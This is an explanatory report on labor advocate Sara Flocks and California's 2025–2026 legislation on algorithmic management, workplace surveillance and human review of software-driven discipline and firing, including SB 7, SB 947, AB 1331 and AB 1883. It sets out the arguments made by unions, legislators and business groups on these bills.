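# Sara Flocks on Algorithmic Management and Human Control of Workplace Decisions

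## Who Sara Flocks is and what algorithmic management means

Sara Flocks is an American labor advocate who directs legislation and strategic campaigns for the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO, the umbrella body of the state's unions (the Federation, also known as the California Labor Federation). She argues that employers use opaque software to watch, rank and discipline workers, and that laws and union contracts should limit this use. Her subject is algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace, and rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. In September 2026 California enacted a law, sponsored by the Federation, that covers part of this subject.

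### Career and present post

The most detailed account of Flocks's career is the California State Assembly's *Biographies of Panelists* (2024), a handout for a hearing on AI in the workplace. According to the biography, she founded and co-directed Young Workers United, a San Francisco worker center for retail and restaurant staff. Worker centers are nonprofits that organize and advise workers, most of whom have no union. The center fought wage theft (employers' failure to pay wages they owe) and won back millions of dollars. Flocks also worked on the city's minimum wage ordinance and ran the campaign for its 2006 paid sick days law, which the biography credits with starting a national movement and serving as the model for California's statewide law. Such handouts are meant to introduce witnesses, and this one cites no source for the sums recovered or the law's national influence, so those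 claims are less reliable than its account of her posts and campaigns.

She also worked for the United Farm Workers and as a labor policy specialist at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, and then spent eleven years as policy coordinator at what the biography calls "the AFL-CIO", which is the national union federation's name but also part of the state body's name. She has a master's degree in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School. Toni Atkins, then leader of the state Senate, appointed her to a state commission on health coverage. She worked on wages, sick leave and enforcement before technology, on which the biography says she had "recently" worked extensively. She treats software as one more matter for labor standards.

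In 2024 her title was Legislative and Strategic Campaigns Director. The agenda for the California State Senate's October 2025 hearing, *Examining The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on California's Workforce* (2025), lists her as the Federation's "Legislative Director." An undated guide, *Resources on tech and work for unions and other advocates*, lists her as a contact for California unions with questions about legislative strategy. On June 10, 2026, she spoke for the Federation on two bills, according to a transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2026). She gave no title that day, but she was doing the same job and very probably still holds the post.

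### The Federation and the bills it sponsors

More than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members belong to the Federation, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions' *About Us*. Membership is voluntary, and the unions cover fields including manufacturing, retail, construction, health care, entertainment and the public sector. The individual unions generally bargain with employers, while the Federation works on legislation and elections and supports their campaigns. It mobilizes 20,000 volunteers in each election cycle, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions' *What We Do*. It also donated more than $2.1 million to members of the legislature in 2024, according to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*. Flocks therefore speaks for an organized interest with substantial influence in Sacramento, as do her opponents, a coalition of industry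 groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber).

In the California Legislature, the "sponsor" of a bill is usually an outside organization that proposed it, and the legislator who introduces it is the "author". In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill. A California sponsor often drafts the text, looks for a legislator to introduce it, supplies witnesses and negotiates changes with opponents.

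Flocks did some of this publicly at the June 2026 hearing. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes presented Senate Bill 951, on layoffs caused by technology, and Flocks testified for it as the sponsor's witness. Assemblymember Chris Ward then asked how the bill would work for public employers, many of which already have union contracts. Flocks answered that school districts already send an annual notice and that the Federation had found a way to spare them from sending a duplicate.

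She does not testify on every bill the Federation sponsors. Later in the same hearing, a colleague testified for the Federation on SB 947, the bill on software and firing. The transcript calls the colleague "Yvonne Fernandez", as does CalMatters Digital Democracy's transcript of an earlier Senate hearing on the bill. This is almost certainly an error for Ivan Fernández, whom UCLA IRLE's *California Labor Policy Strategies* (2026) lists as the Federation's legislative advocate; the bill's author also called him Ivan. The June transcript also wrongly attributes to Flocks the remarks of two people who opposed SB 947, one from the Bay Area Council and one from the state's grocers' association, so anyone who searches the database for her views on the bill will find the opposite of her employer's position.

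In September 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 45 votes to 17 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. In 2026 McNerney introduced SB 947, which California State Assembly analysts described as a narrower version. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, as one of a group of bills (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, CalMatters, 2026). Employers' duties under the law begin on July 1, 2027 (CalMatters Digital Democracy, *SB 947*, 2026).

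### Algorithmic management, monitoring and automation

The term "algorithmic management" is about a decade old. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* recounts that in 2015 researchers applied it to the software gig-work platforms used to allocate jobs, evaluate performance and give workers information. In ride-hailing, for example, an app offers the driver a trip and collects the passenger's rating without a human supervisor. Employers have since brought similar software into warehouses, call centers, shops and offices, where it affects schedules, evaluations, task assignments and dismissals.

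Algorithmic management is easy to confuse with electronic monitoring and automation. Electronic monitoring means collecting data about workers through cameras, sensors, phones or software. Analysts for the California State Assembly, writing about a workplace surveillance bill, listed scanners, radio-frequency badges, Bluetooth beacons, programs that log keystrokes, and webcams that record eye movements and facial expressions. Automation means having a machine do a task that a worker used to do.

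Suppose a woman picks items from warehouse shelves and scans each one with a handheld device, which sends the time of every scan to a server. She scans a box of batteries at 10:02 and her next item at 10:11. Collecting these times is electronic monitoring. It becomes algorithmic management when software uses them to rate her, for example by comparing the nine-minute gap with an allowance of five minutes and adding the other four to her idle time for the shift. When her idle time passes a set limit, the program issues a written warning. The Roosevelt Institute describes a system that automatically generates a warning once enough seconds have accumulated, and another later.

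The server records how long the gap lasted but not the reason for it. She may have been resting, clearing a jammed conveyor, or walking to a bathroom at the far end of the building. If a supervisor looked into the gap before the warning went out, that would be human review, in which a person checks what the software has produced before the employer acts on it. A year later the company buys a robot that fetches the items from the shelves. This is automation, and the software stops scoring her picking because she no longer picks.

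Workplaces often mix all three. At the August 2024 hearing where Flocks testified, Chris Tilly, a UCLA professor who studies retail jobs, gave an example of each from large stores. Self-checkout had replaced cashiers, whose number in grocery stores fell by 14% between 2019 and 2022, while the stores' total workforce shrank by only 3%. Workers who fill online orders carried devices that tracked nearly every move, and at least some Walmart stores posted these workers' scores for all to see. Stores had also added more cameras to shelves and ceilings, which are monitoring without algorithmic management if nobody uses them to judge workers. Tilly could not establish how much managers used them to watch staff.

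Workers managed by software may later be replaced by robots. In a brief on California's policies, the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center, a research center at UC Riverside, warned that workers in repetitive jobs are at high risk of being both displaced and more closely monitored, especially in the warehouse region east of Los Angeles.

California's bills rely on a legal term, the automated decision system (ADS). The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 7 defines an ADS as a computational process that draws on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and whose output assists or replaces a human decision, here one about a worker. Even the program that adds up the picker's idle minutes, which does little more than subtraction, could qualify once a manager relies on its total to discipline her. The scanner in her hand would not qualify by itself because it only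 records.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center and shared a panel with Flocks in 2024, defended this kind of breadth. She told legislators that workplace systems range from simple payroll programs to complex models that predict behavior, and that regulation should cover the whole range. The drawback is that ordinary office software may fall under rules that legislators wrote with firing algorithms in mind.

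These distinctions also apply to the Federation's bills. In announcing the 2026 signings, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms (monitoring), SB 947's limits on discipline and firing by software (algorithmic management) and SB 951's rules on layoffs caused by AI (automation). An argument for one bill does not necessarily support the others. For instance, evidence that robots eliminate jobs has no bearing on whether a manager should check a disciplinary warning before it goes out.

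### Her position and her public record

Three claims make up the position that people associate with Flocks, and her own words support them unevenly.

Flocks has said that opaque systems and surveillance harm workers. In her testimony of August 7, 2024, in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2024), she called the algorithm "a black box", a system whose inputs and reasoning are hidden from the people it affects. She also argued that AI had "supercharged existing exploitation and worker surveillance".

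She has argued nearly as directly that workers should have a say in how employers use the technology. She wanted unions to understand AI well enough to "sit at the table and bargain for the right things", and she pointed legislators to examples in existing union contracts. She told the committee that the Federation had brought together actors, writers, janitors and other union members for a day the previous fall to draw up labor's principles on AI, and she gave the legislators copies.

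On present evidence, the remaining claim, that software should not decide a worker's fate without human review, can be attributed to the Federation more than to Flocks personally. Her 2024 testimony contains no explicit call for human review of firings. The closest she came was to praise the "guardrails and standards" that Bernhardt had just described. One of Bernhardt's principles was "humans in command", by which she meant workers' right to override the systems they work with to prevent harm, not a manager's duty to check a dismissal. The recorded arguments for human review in SB 947 came from Flocks's colleague Fernández, Shane Gusman of the Teamsters union and Senator McNerney. Flocks directs legislative work for the organization that sponsored the bill, so it would be surprising if she disagreed with it.

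Nearly all her quotable statements on algorithmic management come from that one appearance in 2024. The Assembly's labor and privacy committees held the hearing jointly, and she spoke on its opening panel, whose title described AI in the workplace as "pervasive and largely unregulated". Her statement runs to roughly 1,500 words in the transcript, and she skipped some of her examples because she thought her time was up. The hearing was informational, with no bill up for a vote and no business witness on her panel to dispute her claims, so her testimony makes a general case and does not defend particular statutory wording.

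In more recent testimony, from June 2026, she supported stronger enforcement against wage theft on public construction projects when speaking on SB 909. On SB 951, she told the committee that catastrophic job loss from AI "is not inevitable" and that preventing it is a political choice. She also wanted the state to count jobs that companies quietly stop filling, because graduates who never get hired do not appear in layoff figures. None of this testimony addresses software that rates or disciplines current employees.

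The organizers of the October 23, 2025 Senate hearing set aside forty minutes for Flocks to discuss AI's impacts on employees, far longer than her 2024 statement. The 2024 testimony should therefore not be taken as her complete view, but it remains the main basis for the arguments attributed to her on algorithmic management, and no op-ed or long interview supplements it.

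## Her argument against opaque algorithms and workplace surveillance

In her August 2024 testimony, Flocks briefly recounted the history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines. She said an algorithm differs from a loom because people cannot touch it, do not necessarily know what goes into it and cannot yet take it apart. She added that the technology is not neutral, since the companies that pay for it want surveillance, faster work and lower labor costs. She said employers have always spied on workers but can now use data to do far more of it, and that the systems are everywhere and people barely notice them. She concluded that legislators should regulate the technology both when companies develop it and when employers deploy it.

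Most of these steps are factual claims that evidence can support or weaken. Her conclusion also depends on an unstated judgment that the harm is common and serious enough to justify the cost of new rules.

### Three reasons a system can be opaque

Flocks used "black box" for several different problems, and a law that solves one of them may do nothing about the others.

Employers often don't tell workers about the algorithms and surveillance they use. Bernhardt, who spoke just before Flocks, said that American workers largely have no right to know what data employers gather on them or whether anyone sells it. The remedy is disclosure. California's warehouse quota law, for example, requires employers to tell workers their quotas. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations of the law at two warehouses, according to UC Riverside's *Protecting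 Workers in the Age of AI* (2026). The Federation and the Teamsters later sponsored AB 1898, which would require employers to give 90 days' written notice before deploying an AI tool, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026).

Deirdre Mulligan, a UC Berkeley professor, told an Assembly hearing on March 3, 2026 that notice and consent are important but insufficient. She said people cannot judge what a piece of data will reveal once a company combines it with other records. She was speaking mainly about consumers, and employees have even less choice. Josh Black, who described surveillance in Amazon warehouses at the same hearing, said that anyone who wants the job has to use the company's device, according to the CalMatters Digital Democracy transcript. He could not remember whether he had ever signed a consent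 form.

Sometimes the vendor keeps the method secret. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, testified after Flocks about three employment lawyers and a psychologist who had gained access to résumé-screening tools. They found one that gave applicants extra points for the name Thomas, and another that scored the word "baseball" above "softball". They found these faults once they could inspect the tools, so the remedy for secrecy is to give outsiders a legal right to do the same. Voluntary checks may not be enough, because some executives told Schellmann that they avoid testing their tools so that they can deny in court that they knew of any problem. Her cases all come from hiring and she did not name the vendors, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are in software that manages existing staff.

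There are also systems that nobody can explain. When Schellmann spoke German to a tool meant to assess her English, it scored her six out of nine. Many of the developers she interviewed did not know exactly what their tools were doing. In such cases, neither a notice nor reading the code would give a worker the reason for a decision. A regulator can still test whether the results are accurate, require other evidence before an employer acts on them, or ban the system's use.

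Flocks's comparison with the loom fits these unexplainable systems best, but much of the software she objects to is simpler. A program that adds up idle minutes is easy to explain, and workers don't know how it works only because their employer doesn't show them. SB 947 mainly addresses this simpler problem. According to the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employee disciplined or fired primarily on the basis of an ADS may ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data used about them. The law does not entitle anyone to the scoring method.

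### Whether the technology is neutral

Flocks cited spending as evidence that the technology is not neutral. She said that McDonald's, Walmart and Amazon were investing billions in it, and that venture capitalists had put about $290 billion into AI over five years. She prefaced the $290 billion figure with "I think", and it is unchecked. Even if exact, it would be weak evidence, because AI investment also pays for products that have nothing to do with watching workers. She made a stronger point about incentives, which is that vendors have reason to build what employers want because employers, not workers, buy the software.

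The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill AB 1883, quotes a description from MIT Technology Review of software made by Teramind, one of the companies Flocks named. Clients choose their own productivity standards, set thresholds for alerts about "toxic" language and track sensitive files. Some clients work in finance or health care, where strict rules apply. The same program could help a hospital catch a leaked patient record or help a manager find a conversation about pay, depending on the settings. This weakens the idea that the software's purpose is built into its code, but the employer still picks the settings, which is close to what Flocks was arguing.

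In 2026 Burger King announced a headset chatbot called Patty that alerts staff when a soda fountain runs low and also tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

Flocks asked what it would take to develop tools that help nurses and doctors or make hotel housekeepers' jobs "less backbreaking". She did not claim that workplace technology has to serve employers. Her question supports giving workers and the public some influence over what companies develop, which a ban on particular uses would not do.

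### How far surveillance has spread

Lorena Gonzalez, the Federation's president, has called much of the new technology "the old boss with new tools", according to Route Fifty's *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle* (2025). Flocks also stressed the continuity but argued that the amount of data makes a difference. The history in the committee's analysis supports her. Employers hired Pinkerton detectives to infiltrate unions in the nineteenth century, and Henry Ford timed workers with a stopwatch and paid investigators to follow them after hours. Human watchers were expensive, which limited how much any employer could see.

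Software removes much of that limit. In *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) write that employers can now measure time in shorter units, follow a worker's voice or heart rate continuously, flag infractions that a manager would probably have missed, and add up minor ones as grounds for discipline. They wrote for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, and do not count how many employers do these things.

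Flocks said that "literally every worker is impacted". The evidence shows that monitoring reaches very different jobs, but not that it reaches every worker. At the 2024 hearing, a janitor who cleaned a large technology company's offices said she had to install an app on her own phone to clock in, for which her employer paid her $4 a month. In October 2026, the People's Technology Coalition, made up of labor councils and allied groups, published *Bossware Comes to California*. The report names dozens of platforms, according to Lansing (2026) in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, but the number of platforms doesn't show how many workers are affected. When Assemblymember Ward asked Mulligan how anyone could measure the scale of such practices, she replied that their opacity made this "incredibly challenging". The opacity that Flocks criticizes therefore also makes it hard to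 prove that the systems affect every worker.

There is better evidence that workers' data is sent to places where they cannot track it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes a study in which a team from four universities examined nine widely used monitoring platforms to learn whether outside companies received worker data. The researchers recorded 121 instances of the platforms sending such data to outsiders, including Meta, according to Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026). The study does not show whether other platforms do the same.

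### The products she named

Flocks read from a list of products, and the machine-made transcript misspells most of them. "Perceptics" should be Perceptyx, "Humanize" should be Humanyze, "terramind" should be Teramind, and "Xbri" should be Oracle's XBRi.

The committee staff's analysis supports her description of Humanyze reasonably well. She said it monitors conversations between workers, and the staff, citing the company's website, describe identity badges with microphones and sensors that record conversations, speech, movement and location. The analysis supports her description of Teramind only in part. The software can alert managers to particular language, but the analysis does not show that any client has set it to look for the word "unionization", which was her example.

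Her other product claims have not been checked against company documents or news reports. She said that 30% of the Fortune 100 use Perceptyx and that it offers a "union vulnerability index". She also said that Workplace by Facebook let employers monitor and suppress the word "unionization" in chats, and that XBRi rates which cashiers are most likely to steal. Even if the Perceptyx figure is right, those customers do not necessarily use the index.

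She also said that Amazon uses a haptic device that buzzes a warehouse worker's arm to direct movement. This claim is also unchecked, and Amazon may have only patented such a device. There is other evidence that Amazon monitors workers closely. The committee's staff, citing documents workers filed with the National Labor Relations Board, describe handheld scanners that track every minute off task, including bathroom visits and conversations with coworkers. Cameras at workstations also record where products are and log mistakes. Both accounts date from 2022, so Amazon's practices may have changed.

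### Predicting what workers will do

Flocks was particularly concerned about predictive behavior analysis, which uses a worker's data to forecast what that person will do. She told the committee that employers can already get software that estimates whether someone is likely to file a wage complaint or join a union. An employer could act on such a forecast before the worker has done anything, and the worker might never learn why someone else got a promotion or a shift.

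An early version of SB 947 banned predictive behavior analysis outright, according to the California Legislature. The Senate Labor, Public Employment and Retirement Committee gave a definition that covered any system that "predicts, infers, or modifies" a worker's behavior, beliefs, personality or emotional state. That could have included a truck alarm that detects a drowsy driver and sounds a warning. By June 4, 2026, the ban applied only if the employer intended to use the analysis for an employment-related decision, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026).

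The enacted law forbids an employer from using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights, but it has no separate ban on prediction. Because of the word "and", an employer that scores its staff for union sympathy but does not fire or demote anyone appears to comply with that clause. If the scoring itself were illegal, it could still fall under another clause, which forbids using an ADS to violate labor law. The law therefore covers retaliation better than the quiet forecasting that Flocks described.

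### Injuries and stress

Flocks called the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses "extraordinary" and blamed the company for treating workers like robots. UC Riverside's brief cites an analysis of filings with the federal workplace safety agency, which found injury rates at Amazon's warehouses nearly double the US warehouse industry average. It also cites research that found higher rates at Amazon's robotic sites than at its non-robotic ones five years in a row.

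These figures support her claim that the rate is high, but not her explanation of it. Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in order volume, layout or how fully they record injuries. Comparing Amazon's own sites avoids some of these problems, but that comparison isolates the effect of robots and provides little evidence about monitoring. A better test would compare injury rates at similar warehouses before and after a change in monitoring or quotas.

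A link between surveillance and injuries is still plausible. Luis, a former Amazon worker quoted in the brief, said that constant tracking made him work fast, skip breaks he needed and avoid asking coworkers for help with heavy items. Flocks had similarly said that close direction removes the "micro breaks" in which workers rest. According to the committee's staff, employers like Amazon often reply that surveillance is meant to make workers safer, but that purpose does not explain the injury figures. Amazon's specific response to those figures has not been checked for this report.

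The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* concludes that monitoring harms mental health and calls for limits on it. UC Riverside reports that Amazon workers described high stress and fear of discipline, and Luis said he became depressed. Accounts like his are credible evidence of distress, but they don't show how much of it comes from being watched and how much from heavy, repetitive work.

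### The safety defense

Business groups respond that monitoring protects people. Andrea Lynch, a policy advocate for CalChamber, told the March 2026 hearing that technology can detect incidents and capture "violent, unsafe or illegal behavior like theft". She asked legislators to consider these uses and avoid unintended consequences. Sarah Bridges of the California Manufacturers and Technology Association said that many AI tools exist so that employees "go home safely every day". She did not object to targeted rules but warned that vague definitions could cover helpful or harmless systems. Both spoke briefly in public comment and gave no figures on accidents prevented. Flocks's colleague Fernández (also called "Yvonne Fernandez" in this transcript) had said earlier in the hearing that surveillance for the sake of control does not protect workers.

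The strongest business objection to AB 1331 is that it was too broad. As introduced to protect privacy in employee-only areas, the bill would have barred monitoring in break rooms and locker rooms and during off-duty hours, according to CBS News. CalChamber (2025) exaggerated when it said the bill would effectively prohibit "any surveillance technology in the workplace", including security cameras, since the limits applied to particular places and times. CalChamber's *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* (2025) made the more careful complaint that the bill would stop employers from actively monitoring busy areas. An employer might reasonably want a camera in a crowded break room after a fight there.

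Local governments raised a subtler problem with AB 1883, which at first banned tools that infer whether workers are engaging in legally protected activity. Cameras, key fobs and chat programs collect information that could reveal such activity even if nobody is looking for it. Legislators responded by banning particular uses instead of whole technologies. Under this approach, an employer can use a camera to record theft but can't use the same video to infer a cashier's mood. Regulators must then find out what an employer does with its data, which is harder than checking whether a device is installed.

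### What the 2026 surveillance laws forbid

The two surveillance laws that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947 are much narrower than the bills the Federation first sponsored. Neither law has a later start date, so under California's usual rule both take effect on January 1, 2027.

AB 1331 now covers only bathrooms. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), an employer may not use a surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom without a court order, whether or not the tool uses AI. Employees may generally leave tracking devices outside. An employer can still require a badge or personal alarm for identification or safety if the device records no audio or video and contains no AI. The law also lets employers check devices for a worker's entry and exit. A company could therefore apparently still time bathroom visits and count them as time off task, the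 practice Amazon workers complained about.

AB 1883 forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the legislature removed bans from earlier versions on inferring protected activity, judging people by their gait and using facial recognition for discipline. The April version also covered independent contractors, but the final law refers only to employees.

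The law's safety clause is ambiguous. The April version of the bill allowed safety tools only if they did not make the forbidden inferences, but the final wording permits a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that this allows software to read a driver's emotions for safety reasons, and a worker could reply that the ban still applies. The enacted text restricts productivity monitoring and worksite access control only if the tool uses AI to read emotions or collect neural data, although the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said that the bill severely restrained both.

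The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce both laws, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Both laws exempt some aircraft and defense work where federal requirements make the monitoring reasonably necessary. Neither regulates the companies that develop the software, although Flocks had asked legislators to regulate them too. According to KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026), employers have to judge whether products they already own are legal, and it is unclear how many realize this.

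## Whether a person must review decisions to discipline or fire workers

The surveillance laws limit what employers may collect or infer about workers. SB 947 applies later, when an employer wants to discipline or fire someone because of software output. Flocks has not explicitly argued for human review on the record, so the arguments for it come from Fernández, the Federation's allies and several legislators.

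### The case for a human check

At a hearing on April 8, 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), Fernández argued that an algorithm cannot understand "the nuances of everyday human life". An app can record that a driver was late without recording why. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels as independent contractors, in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7 (EFF, 2025). The drivers reported losing their work because of road construction, traffic jams and locked apartment complexes. Nurses who find shifts through apps said their accounts were deactivated after they missed work because of illness or a broken-down car. These are workers' own reports, and they don't show how often this happens.

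The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* (2025) recounts the case of a Mr. Diallo, which legislative staff have repeatedly cited. His entry pass to a Los Angeles skyscraper stopped working, then his computer accounts did, and the next day two people came to escort him out. His manager and director could do nothing. This happened because a manager the company had laid off had never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

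Diallo's case shows what can happen when nobody has the power to stop an automated process, but SB 947 might not have helped him. The law covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation, and excludes "identity and access management tools". The software that locked him out seems only to have acted on an expired contract.

Senator Dave Cortese was more concerned with who answers for a mistake. At the April hearing, he asked how anyone could question a machine at a disciplinary hearing, whereas a human overseer could testify under oath. This argument works best for public employees, who generally have a right to respond before serious discipline. Most private employees in California work at will, so an employer can fire them without giving a reason, and SB 947 does not change that.

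The committee's chair, Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, stressed that a family can lose its home when a worker is fired. That is a good reason to check dismissals carefully but a weaker reason to check minor written warnings, and the law imposes the same duty on both.

### How often software makes the decision

Fernández told the committee that about 60% of managers use AI for decisions such as pay, layoffs and firings, and that 20% of those let it decide without human involvement. Together, the figures would mean that about 12% of the managers surveyed let AI make at least some final decisions.

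The figures come from a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing website, and are poor evidence of how common automated firing is. The Federation's letter on the bill, as quoted in the Senate Labor, Public Employment and Retirement Committee's staff analysis, gives no sample size, question wording or method of choosing respondents. The staff repeated the numbers without assessing them. The survey also groups raises with terminations, so the 12% cannot be read as the share of managers who let software fire people. The quoted figures also don't distinguish dedicated management software from a chatbot that a manager asks for advice.

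Fernández also cited reports about Amazon's warehouses, where he said a system tracking unpaid time off flags workers who exceed their allowance by even a few minutes and automatically generates the paperwork for firing them. An Amazon spokesperson, speaking about Flex drivers and not warehouse staff, said that managers review drivers flagged for poor performance and that no algorithm makes the final decision, according to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*. Drivers and anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that replies to appeals seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded.

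Both accounts could be true, because a manager can approve a dismissal without looking into it.

### Review and rubber-stamping

Fernández told the committee that no employer should be "rubber stamping an ADS output for the sake of efficiency". OnLabor's *When Algorithms Fire Humans* argues that reviewers need to "look behind" the data and the recommendation. For example, software that times a warehouse picker's scans might recommend firing her for idle time when her conveyor was jammed. A supervisor who signed her form along with forty others, without checking, would miss the error. To discover the jam and stop the firing, the supervisor would need time, access to the maintenance log and the authority to reject the recommendation.

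An early version of SB 7 included an appeals process meant to guarantee some of this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), a worker would have had 30 days to appeal to someone who had played no part in the decision and could overturn it. The employer would have had to answer within 14 business days and, if a fired worker won, reinstate them within 21. Legislators removed the appeal before they passed the bill, and SB 947 did not restore it. The signed law also has no provisions on the reviewer's training, independence or workload.

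Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Neither side at the April hearing offered experiments on whether managers do this when they review dismissals. Researchers could test this by giving managers a batch of recommended firings, some based on planted errors, and counting how many errors they caught. If managers caught few, the law would need more detailed rules on how reviewers work.

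### Sole, primary and minor reliance

The bills distinguish three degrees of reliance on an ADS. An employer relies solely on the software if, for example, a program fires anyone who receives a third warning and nobody considers anything else. An employer relies primarily on it when its output carries the most weight, even if a manager also looks at other evidence. The software assists a decision if it contributes at all, as when a supervisor who is about to fire someone for fighting also glances at that person's productivity score.

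No version of the bills defines "primarily", so an employer could avoid the duty to review by calling a score one factor among several. SB 947 partly guards against this. Once someone shows that an employer used an ADS to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the ADS or that it followed the rules. Placing the burden of proof on the employer is sensible because the employer has the records.

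However, the clause appears to contain a drafting error. In the enacted text on GovBuddy, the burden shifts after proof that the employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Legislators had struck deactivation from the main provisions, which now cover only discipline and termination. Because that phrase doesn't mention termination, an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires someone.

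### From SB 7 to SB 947

McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Senate labor committee both quote his veto message in their analyses of SB 947. In the message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use of automated decision systems can harm workers, and he did not object to having a person check a dismissal. He objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that its limit on customer ratings would take away a useful way to reward good employees, and he wanted to see how well new state privacy rules worked before he signed further legislation on firing and discipline.

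McNerney introduced SB 947 on February 2, 2026. The Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9 on May 19, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 53 to 14 on August 30. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 28 to 10.

The new bill, SB 947, dropped SB 7's advance notices but was stricter about human review. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), as sent to Newsom, with the first and final texts of SB 947 on CalMatters Digital Democracy.

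| | SB 7 as enrolled | SB 947 as introduced | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Primary reliance | Any assistance | Primary reliance |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and compile other relevant information, "if any" | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other evidence |
| If nothing corroborates the output | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
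| Notice before use | Yes, to workers and job applicants | No | No |
| Notice after a decision | After primary reliance | After any assistance | After primary reliance |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy, plus supporting evidence, vendor's name and any completed impact assessment | Description of the data |
| Additional bans | Customer ratings as the main input; data collection for undisclosed purposes | Customer ratings as the main input; predictive behavior analysis; some uses of personal data to set pay | None of these |
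| Independent contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can enforce | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | The same, plus workers through their own lawsuits | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

All three versions forbid employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire workers. They also forbid using one to infer a protected characteristic, such as religion or disability, and set a civil penalty of $500.

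SB 7 required the reviewer to gather other information but did not specify what to do if that information contradicted the software's output. The signed law, SB 947, is stronger on this point because the employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

### The forklift and the drowsy driver

Corroboration means evidence, other than the ADS output, that supports the decision. The most substantial dispute at the April hearing was over how much corroboration the law should require.

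Ashley Hoffman, speaking for CalChamber, described software that repeatedly flags an employee for driving a forklift unsafely. A manager comes to watch and sees nothing wrong. When the manager leaves, the alerts resume. Hoffman said the employer could not discipline the driver under SB 947 as it then stood. She argued that the pattern of alerts was enough circumstantial evidence.

Under SB 7, the reviewer would have considered both the alerts and the manager's observations, and the employer could probably have gone ahead. The driver might have argued that the employer was relying solely on the software because it had no other evidence against him. Under SB 947 as introduced, Hoffman was largely right. The employer could have used the alerts only if something else, such as a coworker's account or a damaged rack, corroborated them.

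The signed version lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the data that produced the alert. If the forklift's log shows it moving at 11 miles per hour in an aisle with a limit of 5, the reviewer could rely on the log, and the employer could discipline the driver even though the manager saw nothing. But if the speed sensor reads too high, the log will contain the same error as the alert.

Gusman, the Teamsters' witness, described the opposite problem. Cameras in some members' vehicles had wrongly flagged drivers as falling asleep when they were turning to watch someone who might step into the road. The drivers then had to defend themselves to their employers.

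SB 7 would have required someone to review a drowsiness alert before an employer disciplined a driver primarily because of it, but the employer could have gone ahead even if nothing supported the alert. SB 947 as introduced would have required an independent investigation and some corroboration. Under the signed law, the result may depend on what the camera saves. A reviewer who has the video can see that the driver turned toward a pedestrian and reject the alert, but a reviewer who has only a measurement of how far the driver's head turned may confirm the mistake. No version requires a review if the employer merely asks the driver to explain.

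A strict rule on corroboration could protect a forklift driver who is reckless only when no manager is near, while a loose one could let an employer use a faulty camera's output to corroborate the camera's own error. Testing the sensors would help in both cases, but none of the three versions required employers to do it.

### What business groups objected to

Under questioning from Cortese, Hoffman conceded, "I think there should be a human in the loop," and said the dispute was over "when" and "how much". After the 2025 veto, CalChamber (2025) had also offered to work on "a thoughtful, targeted approach". By then the two sides mostly disagreed about the details, and business groups won many of those disputes.

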